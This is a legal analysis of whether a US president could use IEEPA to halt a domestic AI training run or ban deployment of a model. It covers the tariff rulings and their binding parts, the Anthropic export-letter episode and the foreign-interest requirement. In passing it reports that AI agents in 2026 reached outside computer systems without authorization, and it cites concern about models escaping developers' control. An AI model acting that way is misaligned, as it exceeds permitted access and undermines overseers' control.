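# Could a President Use IEEPA to Stop AI Training or Deployment? The Tariff Rulings and Their Limits

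## What does IEEPA allow, and which uses against AI would be new?

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is a 1977 US federal law that lets the president restrict economic dealings in foreign property during a declared national emergency. Presidents have used it mainly for sanctions, such as freezing the assets of hostile governments, terrorist groups and foreign hackers. In 2025 President Trump used it to put tariffs on imports from all US trading partners. The Supreme Court ruled against him in February 2026, deciding in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the statute gives a president no power to impose tariffs.

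The tariff case was about trade, but IEEPA's wording is broad, and AI companies depend on foreign chips, investors and staff. A president alarmed by an AI system might try to use the statute to stop a US company from training it or offering it to the public. No court has decided whether that would be lawful. The answer depends partly on how far the tariff case's reasoning extends and partly on conditions in the statute that are unrelated to tariffs.

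### The statute, step by step

Congress wrote IEEPA to narrow an older power. *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024), a Congressional Research Service report, traces that power to the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, a wartime law on commerce with enemy powers. During the 1930s Congress extended that law to peacetime emergencies and to domestic as well as international transactions. Later presidents used it to block foreign assets, restrict exports and stop people hoarding gold. In the 1970s congressional committees discovered that the country had been in a state of emergency for more than forty years. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which governs how emergencies begin and end, and then with IEEPA.

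To use IEEPA, a president must first identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's economy, foreign policy or national security. The threat must also have its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States". Chief Justice Roberts, in a part of his *Learning Resources* opinion that five other justices joined, paraphrased this as a threat originating "primarily" abroad. That sounds stricter than "substantial part", but he was describing the statute in passing, and nobody had asked the Court to settle the point. A hacking group in another country easily meets this foreign-origin condition. The condition is much harder to meet for an AI system that American engineers build in Texas, because the danger would seem to arise at home. The president would have to identify a foreign source of danger, such as spies who might steal the system or a rival state that might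 use it against American targets.

The next step is to declare a national emergency with respect to that threat, which only the president can do. Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency on the Senate floor on 2 December 2026, but his speech did not change the law, as Gioino (2026) explained in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*.

An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and some experts regard the renewals as a formality. The 1976 act originally let Congress end one early by concurrent resolution, which needs no presidential signature. After the Supreme Court held this unconstitutional, Congress substituted a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Casey and colleagues count 69 emergencies invoking IEEPA up to 15 January 2024, of which 39 were still running, and found that they often last nearly a decade. Until 2023 Congress had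 never tried to terminate one. A president who declared an AI emergency could therefore expect to keep it for as long as he wanted, unless a court intervened or two thirds of each chamber voted to override his veto.

Only then do the powers themselves become available. The central grant, section 1702(a)(1)(B), is one long sentence, and it helps to take it in pieces:

- It opens with what the president may do. He may investigate a dealing, block it while an investigation runs, regulate it, direct or compel it, nullify or void it, and prevent or prohibit it.
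- The next piece is a list of the dealings he may do this to. The list includes acquiring, holding, using, transferring, importing and exporting property, as well as "transactions involving" it.
- The sentence ends with the kind of property: "any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest."

The last piece is the foreign-interest requirement. Without a foreign interest in the property, section 1702(a)(1)(B) gives the president nothing to act on.

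An order has to satisfy both this requirement, which concerns the property, and the foreign-origin condition, which concerns the threat. If foreign spies are trying to steal a model that belongs wholly to Americans, the threat comes from abroad, but no foreigner has an interest in the property. There is arguably a foreign interest when a Canadian pension fund owns a share of an American laboratory, but if the laboratory's model is dangerous for reasons unconnected with Canada, the threat is domestic.

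The oldest IEEPA emergency, now in its fifth decade, shows how the law is ordinarily used. In November 1979, after militants in Tehran took US embassy staff hostage, President Carter declared an emergency and froze the Iranian government's property within American jurisdiction, including its deposits in American banks. Iran was both the source of the threat and the owner of the property. The freeze bound American banks only because they held Iranian property.

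Courts could test any use of the statute beyond this pattern against two doctrines. The major questions doctrine requires the executive to have clear authorization from Congress, not just ambiguous wording, for a power of extraordinary economic and political significance. Roberts relied on it in a part of his tariff opinion that only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined. The nondelegation doctrine is a constitutional rule that bars Congress from handing its legislative power to the executive. Under current precedent, a statute complies if it contains an "intelligible principle", meaning some guidance that the executive must follow in using the power.

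### Three test orders

In a training run, which often lasts months, a developer processes data on thousands of specialized chips to adjust the numbers inside a model until it performs well. Those numbers are the model weights, stored in a file that anyone with suitable hardware can copy and run. Deployment means making the finished model available to users, usually over the internet with the weights kept on the developer's servers.

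The first hypothetical involves a Delaware corporation with its head office in San Francisco. It is three weeks into a four-month training run at a data center it owns in Texas. A factory in Taiwan made the chips, but the company bought them and has paid for them in full. A foreign government's investment fund holds 3 percent of the company's shares, and several dozen of its engineers are foreign nationals. Nobody outside the company uses the model yet. The president declares an emergency over AI systems that could escape their developers' control or fall into the hands of foreign intelligence services. He then issues a **training-halt order**, which requires the company to stop the run until the Secretary of Commerce certifies that it may safely continue.

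The **deployment ban** applies to the same company some months later. The training run is over, the weights are on servers in Texas and Virginia, and American individuals and businesses pay for remote access. The company has no customers abroad, so no export is involved. Citing the same emergency, the president forbids the company to offer the model to anyone in the United States, paid or free.

For comparison, imagine a company in Shanghai with Chinese owners. It sells Americans remote access to a model on servers in China, and it licenses the weights to an American cloud provider for an annual fee. It also posts the weights of an older version online for anyone to download free. The **foreign-model ban** forbids people in the United States from engaging in any transaction with the company that involves its models.

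The foreign-model ban would be the least novel of these uses. On 26 August 2026, Trump signed a similar order about electrical equipment, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (White House, 2026). According to a legal summary, Mondaq's *Executive Order 14421* (2026), the order can prohibit buying or installing grid equipment if a foreign country or national has an interest in the property and the deal began after the order's date. The energy secretary must also determine that the supplier answers to a hostile or sanctioned country and that the equipment poses an undue risk. The order also covers related software and remote-access services. A lawyer drafting a foreign-model ban could borrow most of these terms, but software that people download for free raises a difficulty that grid equipment does not, because IEEPA exempts informational materials.

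The same drafting would look strange against the American company. Its training run in Texas and its sales to Americans are domestic acts, and their foreign elements (some shares, some staff, the origin of the chips) are incidental to the danger. The official syllabus of *Learning Resources* describes IEEPA's verbs as ways of sanctioning foreign actors or "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". A company that trains a model in its own building does not fit either description well. This does not decide the matter, because the syllabus is a summary by the Court's reporter, not part of the opinion, and the case was not about AI. But the syllabus is a fair guide to how IEEPA is ordinarily used, and by that measure both the training-halt order and the deployment ban would be new.

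### The 2024 proposal

The idea of using IEEPA on a domestic model is at least two years old. In 2024 Governing for Impact, a legal policy group, and the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, published a joint report on what the federal government could do about AI under existing law. In the emergency powers section of one chapter, *The White House*, they suggested that the National Security Council write a memorandum in advance on which AI emergencies might occur and which powers the president could use in each. Their examples included trading algorithms that crash the market by all selling the same asset at once, and AI systems that make biological weapons easier to develop.

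Some of the proposed uses of IEEPA were conventional. The president could freeze assets connected with AI and with "countries of concern", building on President Biden's 2023 order on American investment in foreign technology. He could also sanction foreigners who steal AI source code from the United States.

They went further on "run away or dangerous AI models", suggesting that the memorandum could explore whether the president may investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions and payments related to such a model if it trains or runs on foreign-made semiconductors. IEEPA might then cover even a model that an American company had built and deployed at home, because its dependence on foreign chips might give it a source outside the United States. In support, they cited scholars who think the global economy is now so interconnected that IEEPA probably covers many domestic businesses in a grave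 enough emergency.

This argument has problems that are visible from the text alone. The groups wrote as if the *model* must have its source abroad, whereas in the statute it is the *threat* that must. A chip from Taiwan may be indispensable to a dangerous model without being where the danger comes from. The passage also tests the model only against section 1701, where the foreign-origin condition sits, and does not ask whether any foreigner has an interest in the property, as section 1702 requires. A company that has paid for its chips in full can say that the manufacturer has no interest left in them. (There is a slip in the quotation as well: the groups wrote "unusual or extraordinary threat", where the statute has "and", which is the harder test.)

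The theory's breadth is another reason to doubt it. Most advanced AI chips are made abroad, but so are parts of nearly every complicated product sold in America. If foreign components were enough to meet the foreign-origin condition, it would exclude very little. The groups offered these ideas as something to explore and wrote that each recommendation would need further vetting. They were also writing well before the Supreme Court ruled on the tariffs.

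### Why the question is live in late 2026

During 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, reached outside computer systems without authorization, and the heads of leading AI companies began asking for a slower pace. *‘Beyond our control’*, in The Business Times, reported two such appeals on 30 November. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for the government to have authority to temporarily halt the development of advanced systems. He also urged Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones, and said that Anthropic would delay the first phase of training a new model by at least six weeks. Hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Congress has not created the power that Amodei wants. According to Gioino, a bill from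 Sanders to pause advanced AI has not moved since it went to a Senate committee in September, and Sanders plans to bring it back in January. The White House obtained an accord on controls and audits from six technology companies in September, but it is voluntary, as Arnold & Porter explained in *What’s In A Name* (2026). A president who wanted to stop a particular model before Congress acted would have to find the authority in an existing law.

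As of early December 2026, no president appears to have invoked IEEPA against an American AI developer. The closest thing to a deployment ban came under a different statute. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that Anthropic must obtain a license before transferring its Mythos or Fable models to any foreign destination or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was located. The Straits Times reported in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

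Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which did not require a declared emergency. He used a power to control emerging technologies that the department had never used before, according to an expert cited by The Straits Times in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He said he was worried that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models. On 26 June he exempted certain trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos, and on 30 June Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls altogether, as CNA reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI meanwhile held back the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model simply because the government asked it to.

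It is doubtful that Lutnick had the authority he claimed. The law firm Mayer Brown noted in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026) that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export. A bill then pending in Congress would have granted that authority, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had already sued to set aside the directive. Just Security's essay *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* described the episode as improvisation by a government with no binding procedure for stopping a model.

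The letter is weak precedent for either of the domestic test orders. Lutnick demanded a license for foreign access, and American customers lost the models only because Anthropic had no quick way to distinguish foreign users from American ones. He did not claim a power to forbid an American company to serve Americans, and he did not restrict Anthropic's training runs. A president would have to claim those powers openly to issue the test orders under IEEPA.

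## What did the courts decide in the tariff cases, and which parts bind?

Four courts ruled on President Trump's IEEPA tariffs between May 2025 and February 2026. All four ruled against him, but for different reasons, and those reasons matter for AI. If the tariffs failed because they had no limits, the same objection could apply to any sweeping order under the statute. But an order that simply forbids something has a much better chance if the tariffs failed because they are taxes and IEEPA gives the president no power to tax.

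### The tariffs

Trump relied on two declared emergencies: the flow of illegal drugs from Canada, Mexico and China, and the trade deficit, which he blamed for hollowing out American manufacturing. In response to the drugs, he imposed duties of 25 percent on most Canadian and Mexican goods and 10 percent on most Chinese goods, then doubled the Chinese rate a month later. In response to the deficit, he imposed duties of at least 10 percent on imports from nearly every country. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, in *V.O.S. Selections, Inc. v. Trump*, recorded higher rates of 11 to 50 percent for particular countries.

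Trump changed the rates repeatedly by executive order, without the investigations, hearings and caps that Congress has attached to other tariff laws. In April 2025 he raised the deficit tariff on Chinese goods from 34 to 84 percent, and the next day to 125 percent. Together with the drug tariff, that brought the total on most Chinese goods to 145 percent. In May, after talks with Chinese officials, he cut the deficit tariff to 10 percent.

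### Three lower-court rulings

On 14 April 2025 five small businesses, led by V.O.S. Selections, sued in the Court of International Trade, a federal court in New York that hears customs disputes. Oregon and eleven other states followed nine days later. Two companies that develop educational toys, Learning Resources and hand2mind, sued instead in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. According to Judge Rudolph Contreras's opinion in their case, they manufacture most of their products in China and other Asian countries.

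The trade court ruled first, on 28 May. Its three judges unanimously set aside both sets of tariffs, but they did not decide that IEEPA could never support a tariff. They rejected the worldwide tariffs because nothing limited how high they could go or how long they could last. Congress had also dealt with trade deficits in a separate law, section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which caps tariffs for that purpose at 15 percent and 150 days. The judges rejected the drug tariffs because taxing ordinary imports did not "deal with" drug trafficking, as IEEPA requires.

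Judge Contreras ruled the next day and went further, holding that IEEPA authorizes no tariffs at all, though he gave relief only to the two toy companies. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) by one of the lawyers for the V.O.S. businesses noted both points. In *The President’s Authority to Impose Tariffs*, the legal scholar Chad Squitieri traced the ruling to a sharp distinction between the power to tax and the power to regulate commerce, which he thought was mistaken. On his reading of history and precedent, tariffs can serve either purpose, so a statute that lets the president regulate foreign commerce lets him impose them.

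The government appealed at once. *Tariffs Cancelled By Courts—Or Are They?*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, explains that the Federal Circuit suspended the trade court's order before the trade court had ruled on the government's request for a pause. Importers therefore kept paying the tariffs.

On 29 August 2025 the Federal Circuit, sitting en banc (as a full court), ruled 7–4 against the tariffs. The majority held that IEEPA's power to "regulate" imports did not extend to tariffs "unbounded in scope, amount, and duration". It did not decide whether IEEPA might permit more modest tariffs.

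The Federal Circuit had to address a 1975 appeals court decision that upheld an import surcharge imposed by President Nixon. The 1971 surcharge was 10 percent on dutiable imports and lasted less than five months. When a zipper importer called Yoshida sued, the government defended the surcharge under IEEPA's predecessor, the Trading with the Enemy Act. The Federal Circuit read the 1975 decision as approving only a limited, temporary tariff within rates that Congress had already approved.

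Judge Cunningham, writing for four of the seven judges in the majority, would have held, as Contreras did, that IEEPA authorizes no tariffs. Judge Taranto, writing for the four dissenters, concluded that the statute authorized these tariffs because Congress had knowingly given presidents broad powers for foreign emergencies.

### The Supreme Court's decision, part by part

The Supreme Court heard both cases together on 5 November 2025 and decided them on 20 February 2026, adopting Cunningham's position by six votes to three. Under the Federal Circuit's approach, a future president might have defended a 5 percent tariff lasting three months. That defense is no longer available under IEEPA, because the Court objected to the kind of power Trump claimed, regardless of a tariff's rate or duration.

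The toy companies whose case gave the decision its name had sued in the wrong court. The justices agreed with the Federal Circuit that challenges to changes in the official tariff schedule must be brought in the Court of International Trade. They therefore affirmed the judgment in the V.O.S. case and vacated the one in *Learning Resources*. The district court dismissed *Learning Resources* on 3 April 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Contreras's opinion no longer has legal force, although six justices reached the same result for similar reasons.

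Chief Justice Roberts wrote the principal opinion in five parts, but some of the other justices in the majority did not join all of them. Only the parts that a majority of the Court joined bind lower courts.

| Part | Content | Justices | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | The statute, the tariffs and the two lawsuits | Roberts, Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett, Jackson | Yes |
| II-A-1 | The power to tax, which includes tariffs, belongs to Congress; the president has no tariff power of his own in peacetime | The same six | Yes |
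| II-A-2 | Under the major questions doctrine the president needs clear authorization for these tariffs and does not have it | Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No |
| II-B | IEEPA's power to "regulate … importation" does not include a power to impose tariffs | The same six as Part I | Yes |
| III | Conclusion, drawing on both lines of reasoning | Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No, but its result repeats II-B |

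The formal sentence that begins "we hold" is in Part III, which only three justices joined. This makes no practical difference, because six justices agreed to the answer in Part II-B, where Roberts asked whether the power to regulate importation includes the power to impose tariffs and wrote, "It does not."

The status of Part II-A-2 matters more for AI. It received only three votes, so lower courts do not have to accept what Roberts wrote there about how the major questions doctrine applies to IEEPA. The doctrine itself still binds them because majorities of the Court adopted it in earlier cases, including *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), on power plant emissions, and *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), on student loans. A judge reviewing an order to halt AI training would have to consider the doctrine, but would have no binding ruling on how it applies to IEEPA.

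Gorsuch thought that the vote count understated support for the doctrine, because the three liberal justices had joined Part II-B, which he read as applying it. The text of Part II-B gives this reading some support. Roberts wrote there that the government's historical argument did not "clearly" support its position, a word he took from a 2021 eviction decision that he had cited when discussing the doctrine. But Kagan wrote for all three that the doctrine was unnecessary, so a lower court would have a weak basis for citing Part II-B as a six-justice endorsement of it.

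### What the six justices agreed on

Part II-B is mainly an argument about taxation. IEEPA's long list of powers does not mention "tariffs" or "duties", though Congress has consistently used such words when delegating tariff powers. The government could not name any other statute in which a power to "regulate" includes a power to tax. It conceded, for example, that the Securities and Exchange Commission may regulate securities trading but may not tax it. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids taxing, so the government's reading would have made part of the statute unconstitutional.

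The government replied that IEEPA must allow tariffs because it lets the president "compel" imports at one extreme and "prohibit" them at the other, and tariffs are a milder measure. Roberts answered that tariffs differ from the listed powers "in kind, not degree", because they raise revenue for the Treasury. He was also unpersuaded by the Yoshida case, because one limited decision by a specialized appeals court could not have given "regulate" a settled meaning for Congress to adopt. He thought Squitieri's point that tariffs can be a way of regulating commerce was irrelevant, because the question was whether Congress had given the president this power in IEEPA.

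The government also relied on *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), which arose from the settlement of the Iranian hostage crisis. Roberts called that decision exceedingly narrow and pointed out that even then the Court had held that IEEPA's terms did not authorize the president to suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran.

Almost none of this would directly help an AI company. An order halting training or banning deployment would collect no money, and it would rest on the power to "prohibit", which IEEPA does grant. The government's lawyers would say that the Court struck down a tax and left prohibitions alone, which is an accurate description of the holding.

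One argument in Part II-B would help the company, however. Roberts treated the absence of any earlier president who had found a tariff power in IEEPA as "strong evidence that it does not exist." He also argued from novelty under the major questions doctrine, but six justices joined the part containing this version. A company challenging the first IEEPA order against a domestic model could quote it, and the government would have to explain why novelty counts for less when a president claims a power to prohibit.

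### The separate opinions

Gorsuch joined all of Roberts's opinion and wrote a long concurrence criticizing his colleagues' reasoning. He wrote that the liberal justices had read broad statutory wording generously in past dissents, when the executive wanted to require vaccines, halt evictions, force power plants off coal and cancel student debt. In this case, he argued, they read similar wording narrowly and relied on "context" that closely resembled the major questions doctrine. While making this argument, he noted that IEEPA permits greater restrictions than tariffs, since the president may void or prevent imports outright.

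Barrett also joined Roberts's opinion in full. According to Gorsuch, she sees the doctrine as only routine statutory interpretation. In her concurrence in *Biden v. Nebraska*, which Roberts quoted, she argued that a reasonable reader would not expect Congress to give major policy decisions to another branch without saying so clearly.

Kagan, joined by Sotomayor and Jackson, reached the same result using what she called ordinary principles of interpretation. She stressed that the president claimed the power to set a tariff of any amount, for any length of time, on his own authority alone. Jackson added a short opinion saying she found no intention to authorize tariffs in the House and Senate reports on IEEPA and its predecessor.

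Kavanaugh wrote the principal dissent, which Thomas and Alito joined. He read "regulate" as including tariffs, relying partly on the Yoshida decision, issued two years before Congress passed IEEPA. He also argued that a power to ban imports includes the lesser power to tax them, and that the major questions doctrine should not apply in foreign affairs. Thomas wrote separately that Congress may hand most of its powers, including the tariff power, to the president without limit.

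An AI case could divide the justices differently. If IEEPA allowed a president to ban a model, Kavanaugh's view that the greater power includes the lesser would support restricting it instead. The three dissenters might still object to an order with little connection to foreign affairs, because Kavanaugh's exception to the major questions doctrine depends on that connection. The six justices in the majority are not committed to opposing an order that imposes no tax.

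### What the Court left open

The Supreme Court decided that the power to "regulate … importation" does not include tariffs, but it declined to say what the power does include. Roberts wrote that the Court would "not attempt to set forth the metes and bounds" of that power. The question was not at issue, so any answer would have been dicta, which are remarks that the case does not require and that do not bind later courts.

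The reservation covers only the power over imports. Neither the training-halt order nor the deployment ban involves an import, so the president would have to rely on other powers listed in the same sentence of the statute, such as the power to "prohibit" the "use" of property. The Court had no occasion to interpret those words, and an AI order would raise questions even further from the ones it answered.

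The Court described IEEPA's nine verbs in general terms. The syllabus's phrase "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce" comes from Part II-B, where Roberts wrote that each verb authorizes something a president might do to control such actors or to sanction foreign ones, such as blocking imports or prohibiting transactions. Six justices joined that part, so the description carries more weight than the syllabus.

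How much more of the ruling binds is debatable. Roberts used the description to show that none of the verbs concerns raising revenue. The parties did not litigate whether IEEPA reaches an American company's domestic activity, because every tariff fell on imports. A lower court could therefore treat the description as dicta, though lower courts are usually reluctant to disregard a considered statement by the Supreme Court. The government could also argue that a laboratory with imported chips and foreign shareholders is engaged in foreign commerce.

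The Court also left several other questions about IEEPA undecided. It did not decide whether the tariffs "deal with" the declared emergencies, as IEEPA requires. The trade court had rejected the drug tariffs on that ground. Roberts mentioned the government's claim that courts cannot review an emergency declaration but neither accepted nor rejected it. He did not say what counts as a foreign interest in property, or whether IEEPA would violate the nondelegation doctrine if it did authorize tariffs. When Kavanaugh suggested that Trump could impose most of the same tariffs under other statutes, Roberts replied in a footnote that the Court does not speculate about hypothetical cases.

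The Court also did not say how importers should get their money back. In April 2026 the trade court ordered customs officials to recalculate the affected import bills without the IEEPA duties, and the government's appeal was still pending in August.

### Later decisions

At least one court has since applied the ruling to an IEEPA measure other than a tariff, Trump's suspension of the de minimis exemption, and the president won. Until 2025, the exemption let packages worth $800 or less enter the United States duty-free. On the day of the Supreme Court's decision, Trump signed one order ending the IEEPA tariffs and another keeping the suspension in place. Axios' *Trump wins legal battle to keep cheap imports subject to tariffs* (2026) named the Chinese retailers Temu and Shein among the sellers affected.

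On 13 August 2026, in *Axle of Dearborn, Inc. v. Dep't of Com* (2026), the U.S. Court of International Trade rejected Detroit Axle's argument that ending a tariff exemption is the same as imposing a tariff. The same three judges had struck down the tariffs in May 2025. Detroit Axle, a family-run auto parts distributor, had built its business around the exemption. It repackaged Chinese parts in Juárez, Mexico, and shipped orders of under $800 to individual American customers.

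The judges started with the text of IEEPA, which lets the president "nullify" or "void" the exercise of "any right, power, or privilege" over property that meets the foreign-interest requirement. The exemption is twice called a "privilege" in its own text. Axle wanted to limit "privilege" to common-law rights of ownership. The judges refused because Congress had written "any" and they would not add a limit that Congress had left out.

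The judges then distinguished *Learning Resources*. Suspending the exemption created no new duty, because small packages became subject to the rates that already applied to large ones. They also considered the power limited because it covered only privileges. Axle warned that no trade statute would be safe if the president won. The judges answered that the ruling did not affect those other provisions because Congress had not called them privileges.

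This way of reading the statute would help a president who wanted to stop an AI model. The judges looked for a listed verb and a listed object that matched the challenged action, and once they found them, they were reluctant to read implied limits into the statute. A government lawyer defending the training-halt order would argue the same way, using "prohibit" as the verb and "use" of property as the object.

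The lawyer would also quote a footnote about Axle's reserved argument that no foreigner had an interest in its imported parts. The judges thought the argument too undeveloped to need an answer, but added that any import from a foreign country implicates that country's interests, and that a foreigner can have an interest in property without owning it. The second remark could help a president who pointed to foreign investors in an American laboratory, though it does not show that a small shareholding is enough.

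In other respects, *Axle* was an easier case than an AI order would be. The goods were crossing the border. Congress itself had called the exemption a "privilege" and had already voted to repeal it from July 2027. A House committee had written that the repeal did not undermine the president's power to restrict the exemption sooner. Congress has made no comparable statement supporting a power to stop a domestic training run. The ruling also comes from a trial court, so a district court hearing an AI case would not have to follow it.

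The judges in *Axle* were also imprecise about which parts of *Learning Resources* bind. When they listed what had been "key to the Court's reasoning", they quoted two passages, one on the power of the purse and one on "unbounded tariffs". Both come from Part II-A-2, which only three justices joined. The error didn't affect the outcome in *Axle*, because the binding parts also rest on Congress's control of taxation, but it could in an AI case, where no tax is involved and the breadth of the claimed power might be the challenger's best argument.

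Other courts have ruled against IEEPA orders since February 2026 without relying on the tariff decision. In 2025 Trump issued an order imposing sanctions on people who helped the International Criminal Court investigate Americans or Israelis. Open Society Justice Initiative's *U.S. Court Bars Enforcement of Sanctions that Undermine the Rule of Law* (2026) reported that Judge Jesse Furman in New York had permanently barred the government from enforcing the order against two law professors because it violated their freedom of speech.

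In May 2026 Judge Richard Leon of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *L.C. v. Trump* (2026), blocked sanctions under the same order against Francesca Albanese, an Italian legal scholar and United Nations investigator. She had recommended that the International Criminal Court prosecute Israeli officials and American executives. Her husband and daughter sued, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the president's powers under IEEPA. Leon granted a preliminary injunction because he found it likely that the government had punished Albanese for her opinions, in violation of the First Amendment. He did not reach the IEEPA argument or cite *Learning Resources*.

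An AI developer could likewise argue that a deployment ban suppresses speech. The comparison is imperfect because Leon relied on evidence that officials had acted against Albanese for the content of what she said. A president who banned a model because it could break into computer systems would deny that motive. But if a judge accepted the argument, the developer could win without a ruling on what IEEPA allows.

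## Does the power to "regulate" or "prohibit" reach a training run or a domestic model?

To defend an order under IEEPA's central grant, the government must show that one of the statute's verbs covers what the president did, that the statute lists the kind of dealing he acted on, and that the dealing involves property in which a foreigner has an interest. The training-halt order would "prohibit" the "use" of the company's chips in Texas, so those chips would have to be the property. The parties in the tariff cases fought over the verb, whereas those in an AI case would fight mainly over the property requirement.

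### Nine verbs and eleven objects

The Supreme Court of the United States counted nine verbs in the sentence, from "investigate" to "prohibit". Kagan paired them with eleven objects, such as the acquisition, use, transfer or importation of property, and arrived at 99 actions that the president may take. He may compel a transfer, for instance, or void an acquisition. None of the 99 raises revenue. (Anyone who counts every item in the list separately gets twelve objects and 108 actions, but the point is the same.)

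An AI order would have to match one of these pairs too. Neither training nor deployment is on the list, so the government would have to describe each as a dealing in property, which is easy enough. A company that trains a model uses chips, and a company that sells access to a model enters into transactions involving weights and servers. The president may prohibit both if the property qualifies.

For an outright ban, the government would do better to rely on "prohibit" than on "regulate". Roberts wrote that if "regulate" were as broad as the principal dissent suggested, the other eight verbs would be "wasted ink". But "regulate" suits an order that sets conditions, such as a cap on the computing power used in a single training run, and the dictionary definition Roberts quoted includes "to adjust by rule". IEEPA also lets the president act "by means of instructions, licenses, or otherwise",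 so he can forbid a whole class of dealings and then license exceptions.

### Does a power to ban include milder powers?

Kavanaugh's argument that the power to ban imports includes the lesser power to tax them is intuitively appealing, because a tariff still lets goods in if the importer pays. On this view, it would be odd for Congress to grant the harsher power and withhold the milder one. Roberts accepted that a tariff is "in some sense" less extreme than a ban. But because a tariff raises revenue, he considered it different "in kind, not degree" and outside the spectrum of IEEPA's powers.

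He did not reject the general idea that a power to prohibit includes milder restrictions. Suppose a foreign company owns a data center in Ohio, and the president may lawfully prohibit its use for training. The president could presumably take the smaller step of allowing only runs below a certain size, or only runs that an inspector has approved. But he could not charge $1 million per run for the Treasury, even if the developer would much rather pay than stop. That limit follows from a part of the opinion that six justices joined, though an economist might find it perverse, since a tax is often the least disruptive way to discourage something.

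Gorsuch gave a historical example of the opposite move, from a mild power to a harsh one. In *Ex parte Burnett* (1857), the charter of Cahaba, Alabama, let the town license liquor sales and make rules for its welfare. The town charged $1,000 for a license, fined James Burnett for not having one, and eventually imprisoned him for not paying the fine. The court sided with Burnett, reasoning that so high a fee amounted to a ban and that the charter did not expressly give the town a "prohibitory" power. Gorsuch cited the case, in a concurrence that no other justice joined, as evidence that courts have long demanded clear authority for extraordinary powers.

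An AI developer would want to quote *Burnett*, but Cahaba's problem was that its charter lacked the word "prohibit," which IEEPA contains. If the president's lawyers relied only on "regulate" and set license conditions that no developer could meet, the developer could call the conditions a disguised ban. The lawyers could answer by citing "prohibit" as well.

But neither Kavanaugh's argument nor the word "prohibit" removes the requirement of a foreign interest. If nobody abroad has an interest in the company's chips, IEEPA gives the president no greater power over them that could include a lesser one.

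### What counts as a foreign interest?

Under a broad reading of IEEPA's phrase "any interest", the president may control a company's computers and models if a foreigner holds shares in the company, buys its services or made its chips. The narrow reading requires the foreigner to have an interest in the particular property that the order restricts, such as ownership, a lien or a contractual right to use it. No court appears to have chosen between these readings for an American developer whose foreign links have little to do with the danger.

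The text gives the broad reading real support. Congress used "any" three times in the phrase "any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". The judges in *Axle* treated the same word as a reason not to add limits to a different phrase in the same provision. Being American also does not by itself exempt a company, because IEEPA covers dealings by any person subject to US jurisdiction.

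The government has used IEEPA to shut down organizations based in the United States. WilmerHale's *Limits of IEEPA’s Designation Authority* (2025) describes several cases in which the Treasury's sanctions office froze the assets of American charities. One court upheld the designation of the Holy Land Foundation because it found ample financial ties and coordination with Hamas. Another found substantial evidence that Al Haramain, based in Oregon, had supported Al Qaida and operated much like a branch office of an international network.

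The comparison with an AI company is weak, though. The government considered the charities dangerous because of their foreign ties, since it wanted to stop money from reaching foreign terrorist groups. A foreign fund's 3 percent stake has nothing to do with whether a model might escape its developer's control. As WilmerHale points out, courts may also reject a designation that has no rational link to the declared emergency.

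Two other legal documents fit the narrow reading better. In *Vassiliades v. Blinken* (2025), a federal district judge described IEEPA as authorizing the government to block the property of foreign nationals and entities when it is subject to US jurisdiction. That description settles little, because the judge was summarizing the statute in a case that did not concern American developers. A Justice Department (1980) memorandum to the Attorney General is stronger evidence, because its author wanted the president's power read broadly. The memorandum concluded that President Carter could stop lawsuits against Iran that claimed property in which Iran had an interest, but that it was unclear whether he could stop a plain injury claim that did not involve such property. Even in a dispute with Iran itself, government lawyers thought they might need a connection to particular property.

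Applied to the company in San Francisco, the narrow reading requires a separate look at each foreign link.

The company has paid the Taiwanese manufacturer in full for the chips. Under IEEPA, the president may demand information about property in which a foreigner "has or has had" an interest, but the power to prohibit covers only property in which a foreigner "has" one. This difference in wording is a strong argument that foreign manufacture alone is not enough to justify a training halt. The government might reply that a foreign firm still owns patents or software inside the machines, but it would then have to explain why the same argument would not give the president power over most American office equipment.

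The foreign fund owns shares in the company, and the company owns the chips. Company law treats these as separate property, so the fund could not use its 3 percent stake to claim 3 percent of the servers. The government would answer that IEEPA requires only an interest, not ownership, and that the fund profits if the model succeeds. The footnote in *Axle* about interests short of ownership would support that answer. But if an indirect financial stake is enough, the president could control nearly any large American company whose shares trade publicly.

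**The staff.** The foreign engineers have an interest in their wages, and perhaps in stock options, but not in the chips or the weights.

Some of the company's customers in the United States are probably foreign nationals. A German student in Boston who has paid for a year of access has a contractual right that is arguably property, so the president might be able to stop the company from serving her, though not her American roommate. An IEEPA order aimed only at foreign nationals could still cut off everyone in practice, as the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic did in June 2026. A judge might accept the wider shutdown as a side effect, or might see the order as an attempt to evade the foreign-interest requirement.

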